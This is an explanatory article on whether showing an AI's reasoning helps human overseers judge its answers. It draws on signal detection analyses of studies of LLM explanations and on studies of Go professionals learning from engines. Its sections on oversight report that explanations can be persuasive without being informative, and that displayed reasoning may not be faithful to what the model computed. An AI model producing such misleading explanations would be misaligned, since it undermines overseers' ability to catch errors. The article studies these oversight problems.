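# Does seeing an AI's reasoning help people judge its decisions? Evidence from Go, chess and studies of human oversight

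## What counts as showing an AI's reasoning, and how is better judgement measured?

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, monitors an AI system's decisions and can accept, reject or correct them. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act call for it in high-stakes uses. The overseer may have to judge an answer they could not have produced. One way to help them is to show how the AI reached its decision. Some encouraging evidence comes from Go, where professionals' play improved after they gained tools that showed a superhuman program's analysis as well as its moves. But those players were learning to play Go, whereas an overseer has to catch an AI's mistakes, and seeing the analysis may or may not help with that.

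In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge an AI's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI was DeepSeek R1, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. One question gives four options for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and the AI picks option A, π²/4 − 2. An overseer who sees only this answer can redo the integral, if they know enough calculus, or guess based on how good they think the AI is.

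Now the overseer sees the same answer with a page of working. The working substitutes −x for x, adds the two versions of the integral to eliminate the factor 1/(1 + eˣ), and integrates what remains by parts. It looks competent, and option A is right. But equally fluent working could have ended at option B, which differs from A by one sign. The working helps the overseer only if it makes them better at telling whether the answer is right or wrong.

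### Kinds of displayed reasoning

Palod and colleagues showed different groups of participants different material alongside the AI's final answer. The versions for this integral differ more than a reader might expect from the word "reasoning".

The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text that R1 generated before its answer. It is long and untidy. For example, it contains a rule with a question mark after it, then a derivation of the rule, then a second check of the same point. The reasoning summary is a short rewrite of that trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini. The summary replaces the whole integration by parts with a remark that the necessary calculations give π²/4 − 2, so a reader who doubts that step has to do it themselves.

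A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is fixed. Here a third model, DeepSeek V3, was given the question and the answer and asked to explain why the answer was correct. It would have received the same instruction if the answer had been wrong. The dual explanation came from a prompt asking for reasons for and against the answer. Its case against option A consists mostly of mistakes a solver might make, such as the sign error that would lead to option B. The overseer has to work out that the actual derivation contains none of these mistakes.

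A Go or chess engine, a program that plays the game and evaluates positions, displays several candidate moves, an evaluation of each (often an estimated probability of winning), and the moves it predicts will follow. These outputs have a fixed meaning. A player can test them by trying a different reply and seeing how the evaluation changes, whereas prose from a language model has no such built-in test.

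Researchers also try to read a model's internal computation directly from the activity inside the network. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent work that uses language models to describe models' internal computations in ordinary language. Like other explanations, these descriptions could be wrong.

How much of a model's reasoning an overseer sees depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes a summary, which the newest models leave out unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI says its models' reasoning is also not visible through the interface that outside software uses. Developers can request a summary instead, though users in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* reported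 that one setting was returning empty summaries. An experiment with R1's full trace therefore tests something that users of many leading models never see.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, make a related distinction between a trace and the form in which a user sees it, since the same steps can appear as a list, a plan or a set of subproblems. They also do not treat a trace as a record of what the model computed. How far the displayed reasoning reflects what produced the output is a question of faithfulness, which is separate from whether the display helps anyone.

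### Learning from an AI and judging it

Seeing an AI's reasoning can help people in two ways. They can learn from it and later make better decisions on their own, or they can use it to judge which of the AI's decisions are right and which are wrong. The evidence from Go is about learning.

A learner can absorb a general pattern from hundreds of analysed positions, and an occasional bad analysis does little harm. If the engine is nearly always right, the learner gains by imitating it and never has to find its errors. An overseer has to find those errors and judge each case correctly. Learning from the engine doesn't guarantee that ability, because a professional who has improved a good deal may still be too much weaker than the engine to tell which of its strange moves is the blunder.

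Studies of Go usually measure judgement by the Human-AI Gap, the estimated win probability that a player loses by choosing their own move over the engine's. This measure treats the engine's move as correct, which an overseer can't do because they have to judge whether the AI's answer is right.

Some evidence suggests that being better at a task does not necessarily make someone better at judging advice about it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In five of the datasets, the same people had worked both alone and with AI advice, and the researchers grouped them by how well they did alone. The better performers also did better with advice, but high and low performers showed no systematic difference in how well they separated good advice from bad or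 in how readily they took it. This comparison is imperfect because it includes only cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's, and a strong diagnostician probably disagrees with an AI over harder cases than a weak one does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a better player or doctor is automatically a better overseer.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

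To measure whether seeing an AI's reasoning improves people's judgement, researchers need AI answers whose correctness is known, and they need to compare how people judge answers with and without the reasoning. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that people accept, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Accepting wrong answers is called overreliance, and rejecting right ones is called underreliance. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. If the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, accuracy equals p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

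Accuracy, the measure most people would choose, can change either because an overseer has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones or because they have become more willing to accept answers. Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way of separating the two, developed for tasks such as deciding whether a faint stimulus was present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for oversight.

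The theory assumes that each answer leaves the overseer with an impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and accepts whatever lies above it. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, written c, describes where the threshold sits. Berger and colleagues use these formulas:

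d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the overseer accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The value of c is negative when the overseer is generally inclined to accept answers and positive when the overseer is generally inclined to reject them.

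Wixted's 2026 article on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from memory research in which accuracy is misleading. Two people try to recognise faces they saw earlier. The first accepts 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 84%. The second accepts 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 74%. Their d′ is about 2 in both cases, so their memories are about equally good. The second person's accuracy is lower because they are more willing to say yes.

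In an invented example of how this applies to displayed reasoning, an overseer judges 100 AI answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, under each of three conditions.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 55% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Persuasive reasoning | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 55% | 0.32 | −0.68 |
| Informative reasoning | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

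In the first row, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.5) is 0, so d′ is 0.25. In the second, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.7) is 0.52, so d′ is 0.32. In the third, z(0.8) is again 0.84 and z(0.3) is −0.52, so d′ is 1.37 when calculated from the unrounded z values.

With persuasive reasoning, the overseer accepts ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so the total number of correct judgements stays the same. The small rise in d′ is too small to be meaningful, since the standard error of each estimate is about 0.25 with 50 answers of each kind. The overseer's bias has changed. Palod and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "persuasive but not informative". With informative reasoning, the overseer accepts 55 answers in total, the same number as with no reasoning, but ten more of them are right. A researcher who tested only right answers would have seen the same improvement, from 30 accepted to 40, with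 both kinds of reasoning.

People can also be biased towards rejecting an AI's advice. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its view in only 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which indicates weak discrimination, and a c of about +0.63, which indicates a tendency to stick with their own view.

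Displayed reasoning may even make overseers more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used five language models as overseers to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, with the evidence of any error always visible. When the accounts of how a recommendation was reached were longer and more emphatic, error detection stayed at 99% or above, but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. People may well react differently, but the result shows that an overseer's threshold for rejecting a recommendation can shift greatly while its ability to spot errors stays the same.

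Many studies report only accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 83.6% when the students saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, that gap could be due to chance. Even a larger gap would not have shown whether the students had become more likely to accept answers, more likely to reject them, or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

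The d′ measure also has limitations. It assumes that the impressions follow normal curves of equal width, and it can't be calculated when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Wixted recommends a small correction, so that 25 acceptances out of 25 count as 24.5. The problem is common in small studies. Each participant in the study by Palod and colleagues saw four right and four wrong answers, so anyone who accepted all four right ones had a rate of 1. Pooling many people's verdicts avoids this, but it mixes cautious participants with credulous ones.

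Overseers' reports of how they feel cannot replace these measures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent, an AI that does programming tasks, whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. When they missed these defects, they were often highly confident. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who placed more trust in a model's verdict detected fewer of the errors in its reasoning. Lim and colleagues found that the formats people preferred were not the ones that best helped them verify an answer.

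### When the AI is almost always right

The invented example has as many wrong answers as right ones, but a useful AI is right far more often than that. Suppose the AI is right 95 times in 100. An overseer who accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the five errors. The overseer with informative reasoning still accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. They catch 3.5 of the five errors on average but also reject 19 right answers, so their accuracy is 79.5%, well below that of the overseer who accepts everything.

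Moving the threshold barely improves accuracy. With a d′ of 1.37, the threshold that maximises accuracy yields about 95.1%, but an overseer who adopts it catches only about 7% of the errors. Accuracy is therefore almost useless as a measure of oversight at such a base rate. The more demanding overseer turns away 19 good answers to catch 3.5 bad ones, which is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 5.4 times the harm of a needless rejection. That is more plausible for a cancer diagnosis than for a film recommendation.

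Researchers deal with this by changing either the proportion of wrong answers or how much they count in the score. Palod and colleagues made the AI wrong half the time, because a near-perfect AI would have made every kind of explanation look good. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about a model that is right 90% of the time, and they built a score in which right and wrong answers count equally however rare the wrong ones are. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments on supervising AI in the more realistic situation where judges know that the system is usually right. It concludes that giving them meaningful help is hard.

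Acceptance rates from a balanced test may not carry over to ordinary work, because people set their threshold partly by how often they expect the AI to be wrong. They are more suspicious of an AI that is wrong half the time than of one that is wrong once in twenty. d′ does not depend on the threshold or on the mix of right and wrong answers, so in theory it should carry over better, provided that overseers examine each answer just as closely when errors are rare.

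## What happened when Go players could see an engine's reasoning as well as its moves?

The main Go study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), measured the quality of the moves that professionals chose for themselves in official matches against other people, so it has no hit rates or false alarms. It compared three periods: before any engine had beaten a top professional, after players could watch such an engine play, and after they could also inspect an engine's analysis. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) is a shorter account of the same data, presented to the Cognitive Science Society.

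Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each player tries to surround more territory than the other and can capture the other's stones by enclosing them completely.

### From moves alone to displayed analysis

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, using tactics that professionals found unorthodox. DeepMind retired it from competition in May 2017, and Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the company would publish 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself. Shi Yue, a world champion who had seen some of them, said they were how he imagined games "from far in the future".

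These records showed where AlphaGo had placed each stone. Players had to work out the reasons among themselves, and Shin and colleagues describe heated debates about them. A tool showing AlphaGo's analysis was one of the top requests at AlphaGo's last event, and Hassabis and Silver said one was on the way. It appeared in December 2017 as AlphaGo Teach, which gave win rates for moves in 6,000 popular openings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017). Before then, players had mostly seen only its moves, although DeepMind's commentaries on the Lee Sedol match included some of AlphaGo's own assessments, as the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reported.

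The second event is the release of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, wrote it as a free reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo whose design DeepMind had published. According to the Leela Zero project's introduction, the code came without a trained neural network, the part that makes the program strong. Training one would have taken about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so volunteers pooled their computers. Users also needed a separate program to display the board and the engine's analysis.

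Lizzie, one of these display programs, had reached version 0.3 by the end of March 2018, when Gomoto (2018) recommended it as a learning tool in *Lizzie*, a thread on a Go forum. A version with a graph of win rates and a tree of alternative continuations followed in April. The change that began in October 2017 therefore took some months to reach players.

Lizzie draws coloured circles on the points where the engine is evaluating a move. One of Lizzie's programmers explained the circles later in the *Lizzie* thread. The upper number is the estimated chance of winning for the player about to move, if they play there. The lower number is the number of visits, or how many times the engine has examined the position after that move. The engine spends most of its visits on the most promising moves. The move with the most visits appears in bright green and is the one the engine would play at that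 moment.

The screen also shows each player's current chance of winning and the sequence of moves the engine predicts after each candidate move. A player who disagrees with the engine can put a stone where they think it belongs and see the estimated loss and how the engine would exploit the move. They can do this at any point in their own past games, which lets them find where they were too optimistic or pessimistic about their position.

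A strong British amateur in Gomoto's thread used Lizzie to go through the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Move 37 is famous because a human would almost never play it. Leela Zero, running on a laptop at fewer than ten visits a second, ranked it third within a dozen visits. After a few hundred more, it still rated the move well but did not rank it first. The same amateur found that the engine could be wrong when it had little time. In another game, it kept heading into a disastrous ladder, a forced chase across the board, for a while.

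Shin and colleagues divide a player's skill into their evaluation of a position and their strategy, the rules they use to choose a move. After a match, players review the moves and adjust both. Players studying AlphaGo's games could only guess at the program's evaluations and at what it would have done if the opponent had replied differently. Leela Zero's percentages showed them its evaluations, and the predicted sequences showed them its strategy.

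The study's term "reasoning processes" refers to the numbers and variations that Lizzie displays. Lizzie doesn't explain in words why a move is good, so players had to work out any general principle from these themselves.

### Measuring what a move gives away

The formula for the Human-AI Gap is:

Gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The engine, here Leela Zero, values both positions.

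Suppose it is Black's turn and Leela Zero would play in a corner, which it estimates would give Black a 56% chance of winning. The player instead extends along the side, for an estimated 52.5% chance. The gap is 56 − 52.5 = 3.5 percentage points. A worse move that left Black at 44% would have a gap of 12 points, and the engine's own choice would have a gap of zero.

Some earlier research on chess counted how often a player's move matched the engine's. That method would treat the 3.5-point move and the 12-point move as equally wrong. The gap also puts moves from different positions on one scale, because it compares each move with the best the engine could find in that position. A player who is losing badly, with a 20% chance of winning if they find the engine's move, loses only one point by choosing a move worth 19%. Measuring the gap requires an engine much stronger than the players, because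 one at their own level couldn't judge their moves reliably.

Shin and colleagues collected the results of 30,995 matches between 357 Korean professionals, and records of 1,357,523 moves from January 2014 to March 2020. Detailed records did not exist for every match, and at the average of 216 moves a match, the recorded moves amount to a little over 6,000 complete games. The researchers had Leela Zero choose a move in each position and evaluate both its move and the player's.

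The mean gap was 3.49 percentage points in the 2020 version and 3.52 in the 2021 version. The median was only 1.68, because most moves lost the player little and a minority of bad ones raised the mean.

If the gap measures how well people play, winners should have smaller gaps than losers. Across nearly a million moves, Shin and colleagues found a mean gap of 3.43 points for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference of 0.45 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but each player makes about 108 moves in an average match, so small differences can add up. The researchers left out moves after the 150th because Leela Zero's estimates were inaccurate near the end of the Korean matches. The engine used the Chinese rule for compensating White for Black's first move, while the Korean matches used a different one.

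A case of cheating also showed that the measure responds when a player's moves come closer to an engine's. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament match against a leading player, and she confessed two months later. Her mean gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match, compared with 2.35 in the 51 other matches of her career. Her moves were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.13 points instead of 4.30.

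### When and where play improved

Shin and colleagues averaged the gap over successive blocks of ten moves to see where in a match players had improved. In all three periods, the gap was small at the start, rose to a peak and then shrank. They suggest that good moves are fairly easy to find at first, because the stones hardly affect one another, but become harder to find once groups of stones collide and the fighting gets complicated. Towards the end, they suggest, few sensible moves are left.

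The gap was barely smaller in the months after AlphaGo's victory than in the months before it. After Leela Zero's release it was clearly smaller, but only for moves 1 to 50. For moves 51 to 140, the curve for the period after the release overlaps the one from before AlphaGo's victory. The 2021 paper counts each player's moves separately, so the improvement covers the first 50 stones each player places, or nearly half of an average match.

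Play did not improve in the middle of the game. Shin and colleagues suggest that positions there may be too complex, and too different from one match to the next, for players to find principles they can reuse. Professionals may also have decided that their study time was better spent on the early game.

The averages for each period do not allow for differences between the players who happened to be active at the time. A period with more matches between strong players would show smaller gaps even if nobody had improved. The researchers therefore averaged each player's gap over the first 50 moves for every month, and fitted this equation:

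Gap(i, t) = α(i) + τ(t) + ε(i, t)

Here i is a player and t is a month. α(i) is a constant for each player that accounts for lasting differences in skill, τ(t) is the level common to all players in that month, and ε(i, t) is the residual. The monthly levels changed little between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, then fell gradually.

### The comparison with players in military service

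A fall in the monthly levels shows when play improved, but something else that happened in Go in late 2017 could have caused it. The researchers needed a comparison group of professionals who had no access to the engines during the same months, and they found one among South Korean players doing mandatory military service.

South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Players in service mostly stayed on their bases, with a short leave every other month, and entered at most one tournament a month, according to match records. They had neither the time nor the powerful computer needed to study with an engine. Shin and colleagues used official service records to find players who were serving when the programs became available and went without access for at least six months. They compared these players with players who were not serving.

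The method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two groups. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average gap fell from 3.0 to 2.6 points for players with access and from 3.1 to 3.0 for the soldiers. The first group improved by 0.4 points and the second by 0.1. If the first group would also have improved by 0.1 without access, then access accounts for the remaining 0.3, and the estimated effect is −0.3. A negative effect means that access brought players' moves closer to the engine's in quality.

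The actual equation adds one term to the earlier one:

Gap(i, t) = α(i) + τ(t) + β × access(i) × after(t) + ε(i, t)

The variable access(i) is 1 for players who were not in service and 0 for those who were, and after(t) is 1 in the months after the event and 0 before it. The coefficient β is the effect of access, which Shin and colleagues estimated for each period relative to the months before AlphaGo's victory. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

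| Period | Effect of access (percentage points per move) | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | −0.076 | 0.133 | −0.34 to +0.18 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | −0.278 | 0.094 | −0.46 to −0.09 |
| Both periods together | −0.157 | 0.099 | −0.35 to +0.04 |

The effects are in percentage points of win probability per move, averaged over a player's first 50 moves in a match. While players could see only AlphaGo's moves, the estimated effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. After Leela Zero's release, the effect was almost three times its standard error, which would be unlikely if access to the engine had made no difference. The confidence interval for the AlphaGo period is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one estimated after Leela Zero's release.

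The effect of 0.278 points per move is about 8% of the mean gap of 3.5 points. This comparison is rough because the mean includes moves from later in the game, but it shows that players with access remained far from the engine's level. Over 50 moves, however, a player with access loses about 14 fewer points of win probability, which is a considerable advantage against an opponent who had not improved. The effect is also about three-fifths of the difference between winners and losers.

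The 2021 paper plots the monthly gap for each group separately. For players with access, the gap showed no significant change in most months before Leela Zero's release and a significant reduction in most months after it. For the soldiers, it stayed roughly flat throughout and differed significantly only in April 2018.

Soldiers might have played worse because they rarely competed, which would have made players outside the military seem to gain from their engines. To check for this, Shin and colleagues ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where the supposed cause is absent. They repeated their analysis on players who had to serve in 2015 and players who did not, using only matches from before AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, when nobody had a superhuman engine.

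The estimate was 0.081 points, with a standard error of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95% interval, from about −0.10 to +0.26, just excludes an effect of 0.278 in either direction. Service alone is therefore unlikely to explain all of the later difference, though it could explain part of it.

### What the researchers concluded

Shin and colleagues (2021) conclude that professional players began to make better decisions only after they gained insight into the reasoning processes of open-source programs. Observing the "mere actions" of an AI that had beaten a champion had not improved their decisions. The researchers argue that humans can learn from an AI whose computation they cannot fully understand, "provided that they have access to the reasoning processes of AI".

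The 2020 version concludes that an AI meant to improve people's decisions will be more effective if they can understand its outputs for themselves than if they have to memorise them without understanding. That follows only if the displayed analysis caused the improvement. The same programs also gave professionals a superhuman opponent to practise against, which could also explain it.

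## Was it the reasoning that improved the Go players?

Professionals played clearly better openings at the end of the 2010s than in 2015. Shin and colleagues credit seeing an engine's reasoning, but it is less clear that this caused the improvement. At about the same time as players gained access to the engines' candidate moves, evaluations and continuations, the same programs also gave them an opponent stronger than any human, instant evaluations of every move in their past games, and a way to analyze any position.

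### A second study of the improvement

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 games from 2015 through 2019. They also used Leela Zero to compare each move with the engine's own choice, but they concentrated on the first thirty moves of a game, fifteen by each player. They compared moves before and after February 2017, when a free engine called Leela received a major update. Before the update, professionals' opening moves were on average 2.47 percentage points of win probability worse than Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points smaller, a fall of about 30%.

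Players also made 33.7% fewer errors, which Choi and colleagues define as moves that leave the player's chance of winning at least ten percentage points lower than after their previous move. The largest single drop in a game shrank by 21.9%.

Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Weaker players gained somewhat more than stronger ones, with improvements of 49.3% in the bottom fifth and 44.8% in the top tenth. In an earlier version of the study, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Choi, Kim and colleagues also found that Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players.

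Nobody has records of which professionals used an engine, so the researchers used age and country as stand-ins. They acknowledge that they have no clean control group, because older players and Japanese players used engines too. The stand-ins also can't show what the players learned from. Japan counts as less exposed because it hosted no AlphaGo match and people there searched for "AlphaGo" less often, but these facts reflect interest in AlphaGo, which mostly showed only its moves. Age is also ambiguous, because young players may be quicker both to copy a strange move and to install analysis software.

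The two teams also describe the same kind of screen differently. Shin and colleagues call what it shows reasoning, while Choi and colleagues mostly treat it as feedback. According to Choi and colleagues, AI "does not yet explain why a particular choice has better outcomes", but it can show people whether a choice was good or poor.

### Practice, feedback and sheer volume

The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that players look at the reasoning much. His impression from Go forums on Reddit is that people use Lizzie to find the moves where their win rate suddenly dropped, and then study those. He suggests that a freely available engine helped because it let players see a great many examples of strong play. He thinks that relying on rules of thumb simple enough to explain may have been holding human players back.

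Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, described something similar in an interview that Choi and colleagues quote. Players used to replay their games together and discuss which moves were mistakes. He said engines made this almost meaningless, because a drop in win rate from 60% to 40% shows that a move was an error, and a drop from 80% to 20% shows that it was a critical one. A player can see this from the win rate alone, without the continuations. But in another interview, he said he also looks at the engine's suggested moves, reviews other positions, and uses the engine to predict what opponents will play in the opening.

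A fairly strong amateur replied to Karlsson's essay that casual players on Reddit are a poor guide to professionals. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, often explores variations in depth when he analyses games in his online broadcasts. The amateur also explained that a single recommended move teaches little because a slight change in the surrounding stones can make a different move best, so a player can't tell where else the recommendation applies.

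Suppose the engine recommends move X, and the player thinks the reply Y would refute it. In the engine's predicted continuation, the opponent plays something else, so the player tries Y on the board, looks at the engine's answer, and discovers that Y fails because of one particular stone. From then on, the player knows to look for that stone. Players can't test a reply this way with AlphaGo's published games.

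The amateur thinks this account is compatible with Karlsson's, because exploring many such variations may be what trains a player's pattern recognition. That is plausible, but it makes the Go evidence less relevant to oversight. An overseer reading a language model's reasoning trace would have to follow an argument and check its steps, which a player isn't doing when absorbing patterns from thousands of continuations.

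The players may also have improved by practicing against a strong opponent. Choi and colleagues tested this by checking for an improvement after Crazy Stone, an older Go program, was released in 2015. They found none and concluded that more frequent practice did not cause the later gains. But Crazy Stone's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on game results, was just under 2,000, while the best humans were at around 3,800. A program that much weaker would almost never beat a top professional, so we can infer little from this result about practice against an engine that always wins.

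Chess offers some evidence that such practice can help. Choi and colleagues discuss a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) of the chess computers sold from the late 1970s onwards. Those computers gave only a single move, yet access to them improved the results of players who were weaker than the machines. Every Go professional is weaker than Leela Zero. To test whether the displayed analysis added anything, researchers would need a group of professionals who could play against a superhuman engine, or get its verdicts, without seeing its continuations. Neither study has such a group.

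### Slow learning from AlphaGo's moves

The improvement after October 2017 could also be a delayed effect of AlphaGo, whose 50 games against itself came out only about five months before Leela Zero. Professionals had to work out the purpose of AlphaGo's moves and then learn to use the new ideas in tournaments, which could easily have taken a year or more.

The improvement was gradual, as this explanation predicts. After allowing for the slight upward trend before February 2017, Choi and colleagues found that the additional gain grew by about 0.12 points per quarter. On their fitted line, it rose from about 0.15 points in the spring of 2017 to 1.3 points at the end of 2019. The same pattern could also arise if players adopted the new tools slowly or if the tools themselves improved.

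The comparison with players in military service doesn't rule out a delayed effect of AlphaGo's games. Service kept those players away from engines, but it also left them less time to study the games and discuss them with other professionals. If AlphaGo's ideas were still spreading in 2018, they would have missed those too. The placebo test doesn't rule it out either, because it used players who served in 2015, when there was no superhuman play to study. It suggests that service did little harm to a player's moves when there was little new to learn.

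The 2021 version of the study by Choi and colleagues has better evidence on timing. For each quarter, it estimates how much more the young players had improved than the old ones since the first quarter of 2017. It also compares players in China and South Korea with those in Japan in the same way.

| Quarter | Extra gain of younger players (points) | Extra gain of Chinese and South Korean players (points) |
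|---|---|---|
| April to June 2017 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| July to September 2017 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| October to December 2017 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| January to March 2018 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| April to June 2018 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| July to September 2018 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The standard errors are around 0.05 points, so the small changes may be noise, but both columns jump at the start of 2018 and stay high. That was the first full quarter after the release of Leela Zero, and nearly two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. If ideas had spread slowly from AlphaGo's games, they would more likely have produced a steady rise, so the jump is better explained by the tools than by a delayed effect of those games. Lizzie was still being developed that spring, slightly too late to fit the jump, but AlphaGo Teach had been available since December.

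### An earlier engine that displayed its analysis

Shin and colleagues treat March 2016 to October 2017 as a period when players could see an AI's moves but not its reasoning. That is true of AlphaGo, with small exceptions, but not of every engine. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela Zero, had already written the free engine Leela. Its download page, *Leela*, has a dated list of changes.

| Version | Date | New features |
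|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 September 2016 | A window with an evaluation of each candidate move, and the expected continuation when the user clicks on one |
| 0.8 | 17 November 2016 | Freedom to try out any move on the board during analysis |
| 0.9 | 18 February 2017 | A value network, which is a neural network that estimates who is winning |
| 0.10 | 18 May 2017 | A clickable graph of win rates over the game, and continuations drawn on the board as numbered stones |

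By May 2017, a player with an ordinary computer could see most of what Lizzie would later show. Evaluations and continuations were available for nearly 13 of the 19 months in the supposed "moves only" period.

How much this matters depends on how strong Leela was. Choi and colleagues call the February 2017 version the first public program to outperform the best human player, but the ratings chart in their 2021 paper includes several versions of AlphaGo and omits Leela. *Leela* puts the program's strength at "over 9 dan", depending on hardware, without naming a scale. Nine dan is the top professional rank, but Go servers also give it to amateurs. Leela's networks had learned from human games, and the May 2017 changes include fixes for blind spots and a lower risk of blunders. Leela was probably strong but weaker than the best professionals.

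If Leela was superhuman, professionals could see a superhuman engine's reasoning eight months before the date Shin and colleagues use, but it helped them little during those months. That would count against the study's conclusion, unless few professionals used Leela or those who did needed more time to learn from it.

If Leela was weaker than the best professionals, the history better supports the conclusion that seeing the reasoning improved the players. AlphaGo was superhuman but showed almost none of its analysis, Leela showed its analysis but wasn't superhuman, and play improved clearly only once an engine offered both. But Leela Zero was also the first superhuman engine that players could use at home to analyse their own games. It gave them superhuman verdicts and superhuman continuations at the same time, so we can't tell from the history which mattered.

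Other tools arrived later in the same period. In February 2019, Facebook AI Research (2019) released a Windows version of ELF OpenGo, an engine that had won all 20 of its games against top professionals, so that players could train with it. It also released the engine's analysis of 87,000 professional games. An effect averaged over the months up to March 2020 also includes whatever players learned from these tools.

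### Comparing the two estimates

The estimated effect of access was statistically significant after Leela Zero's release, at −0.278 points per move, but not before it, at −0.076. The case that the reasoning improved the players rests on this contrast. But one estimate can be significant and another not even when the true effects are the same, and Shin and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two estimates differ significantly from each other.

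Their published figures allow a rough calculation, which is not part of their study. If the two estimates are independent, then:

Difference = −0.278 − (−0.076) = −0.202

Standard error = √(0.094² + 0.133²) ≈ 0.163

The difference is about 1.2 times its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from −0.52 to +0.12. If the two effects were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five.

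The assumption that the two estimates are independent is probably wrong, because both use the same baseline, the months before AlphaGo's victory, and many of the same players. Their errors are therefore likely to be positively correlated, which would make the standard error of the difference smaller. The difference would be significant at the 5% level if the correlation were about 0.64 or higher, which is possible. Anyone with the original data could test the difference directly by estimating both effects in a single model.

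The monthly averages are better evidence that something changed in late 2017, but they can't show that engines caused it.

### Copying the engine

The professionals learned from Leela Zero, which was also used to score their moves. A player who copied its choices would score better even in positions where those choices were wrong. The improvement was also concentrated in the opening, the easiest part of the game to memorise. Choi and colleagues found that the extra gain of younger players shrank from 0.203 points over the first 30 moves to 0.050 over the first 180. They suggest that engines help most where uncertainty is greatest, but memorising openings would produce the same pattern.

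Choi and colleagues also found that players chose the engine's top move more often after February 2017. Younger players' rate of choosing it rose by 3.1 percentage points relative to older players, and their rate of choosing one of the engine's top five moves rose by 1.8 points. Choi and colleagues take this as confirmation that players learned from AI. The result suggests that the engines were the source of the improvement, but it would also be expected if players were copying the engines' moves.

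Game results provide a check that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 through 2019. Some of that rise may have been unrelated to engines, because many of the younger players were still developing. After adjustment for rank and lasting differences between players, the younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of that increase.

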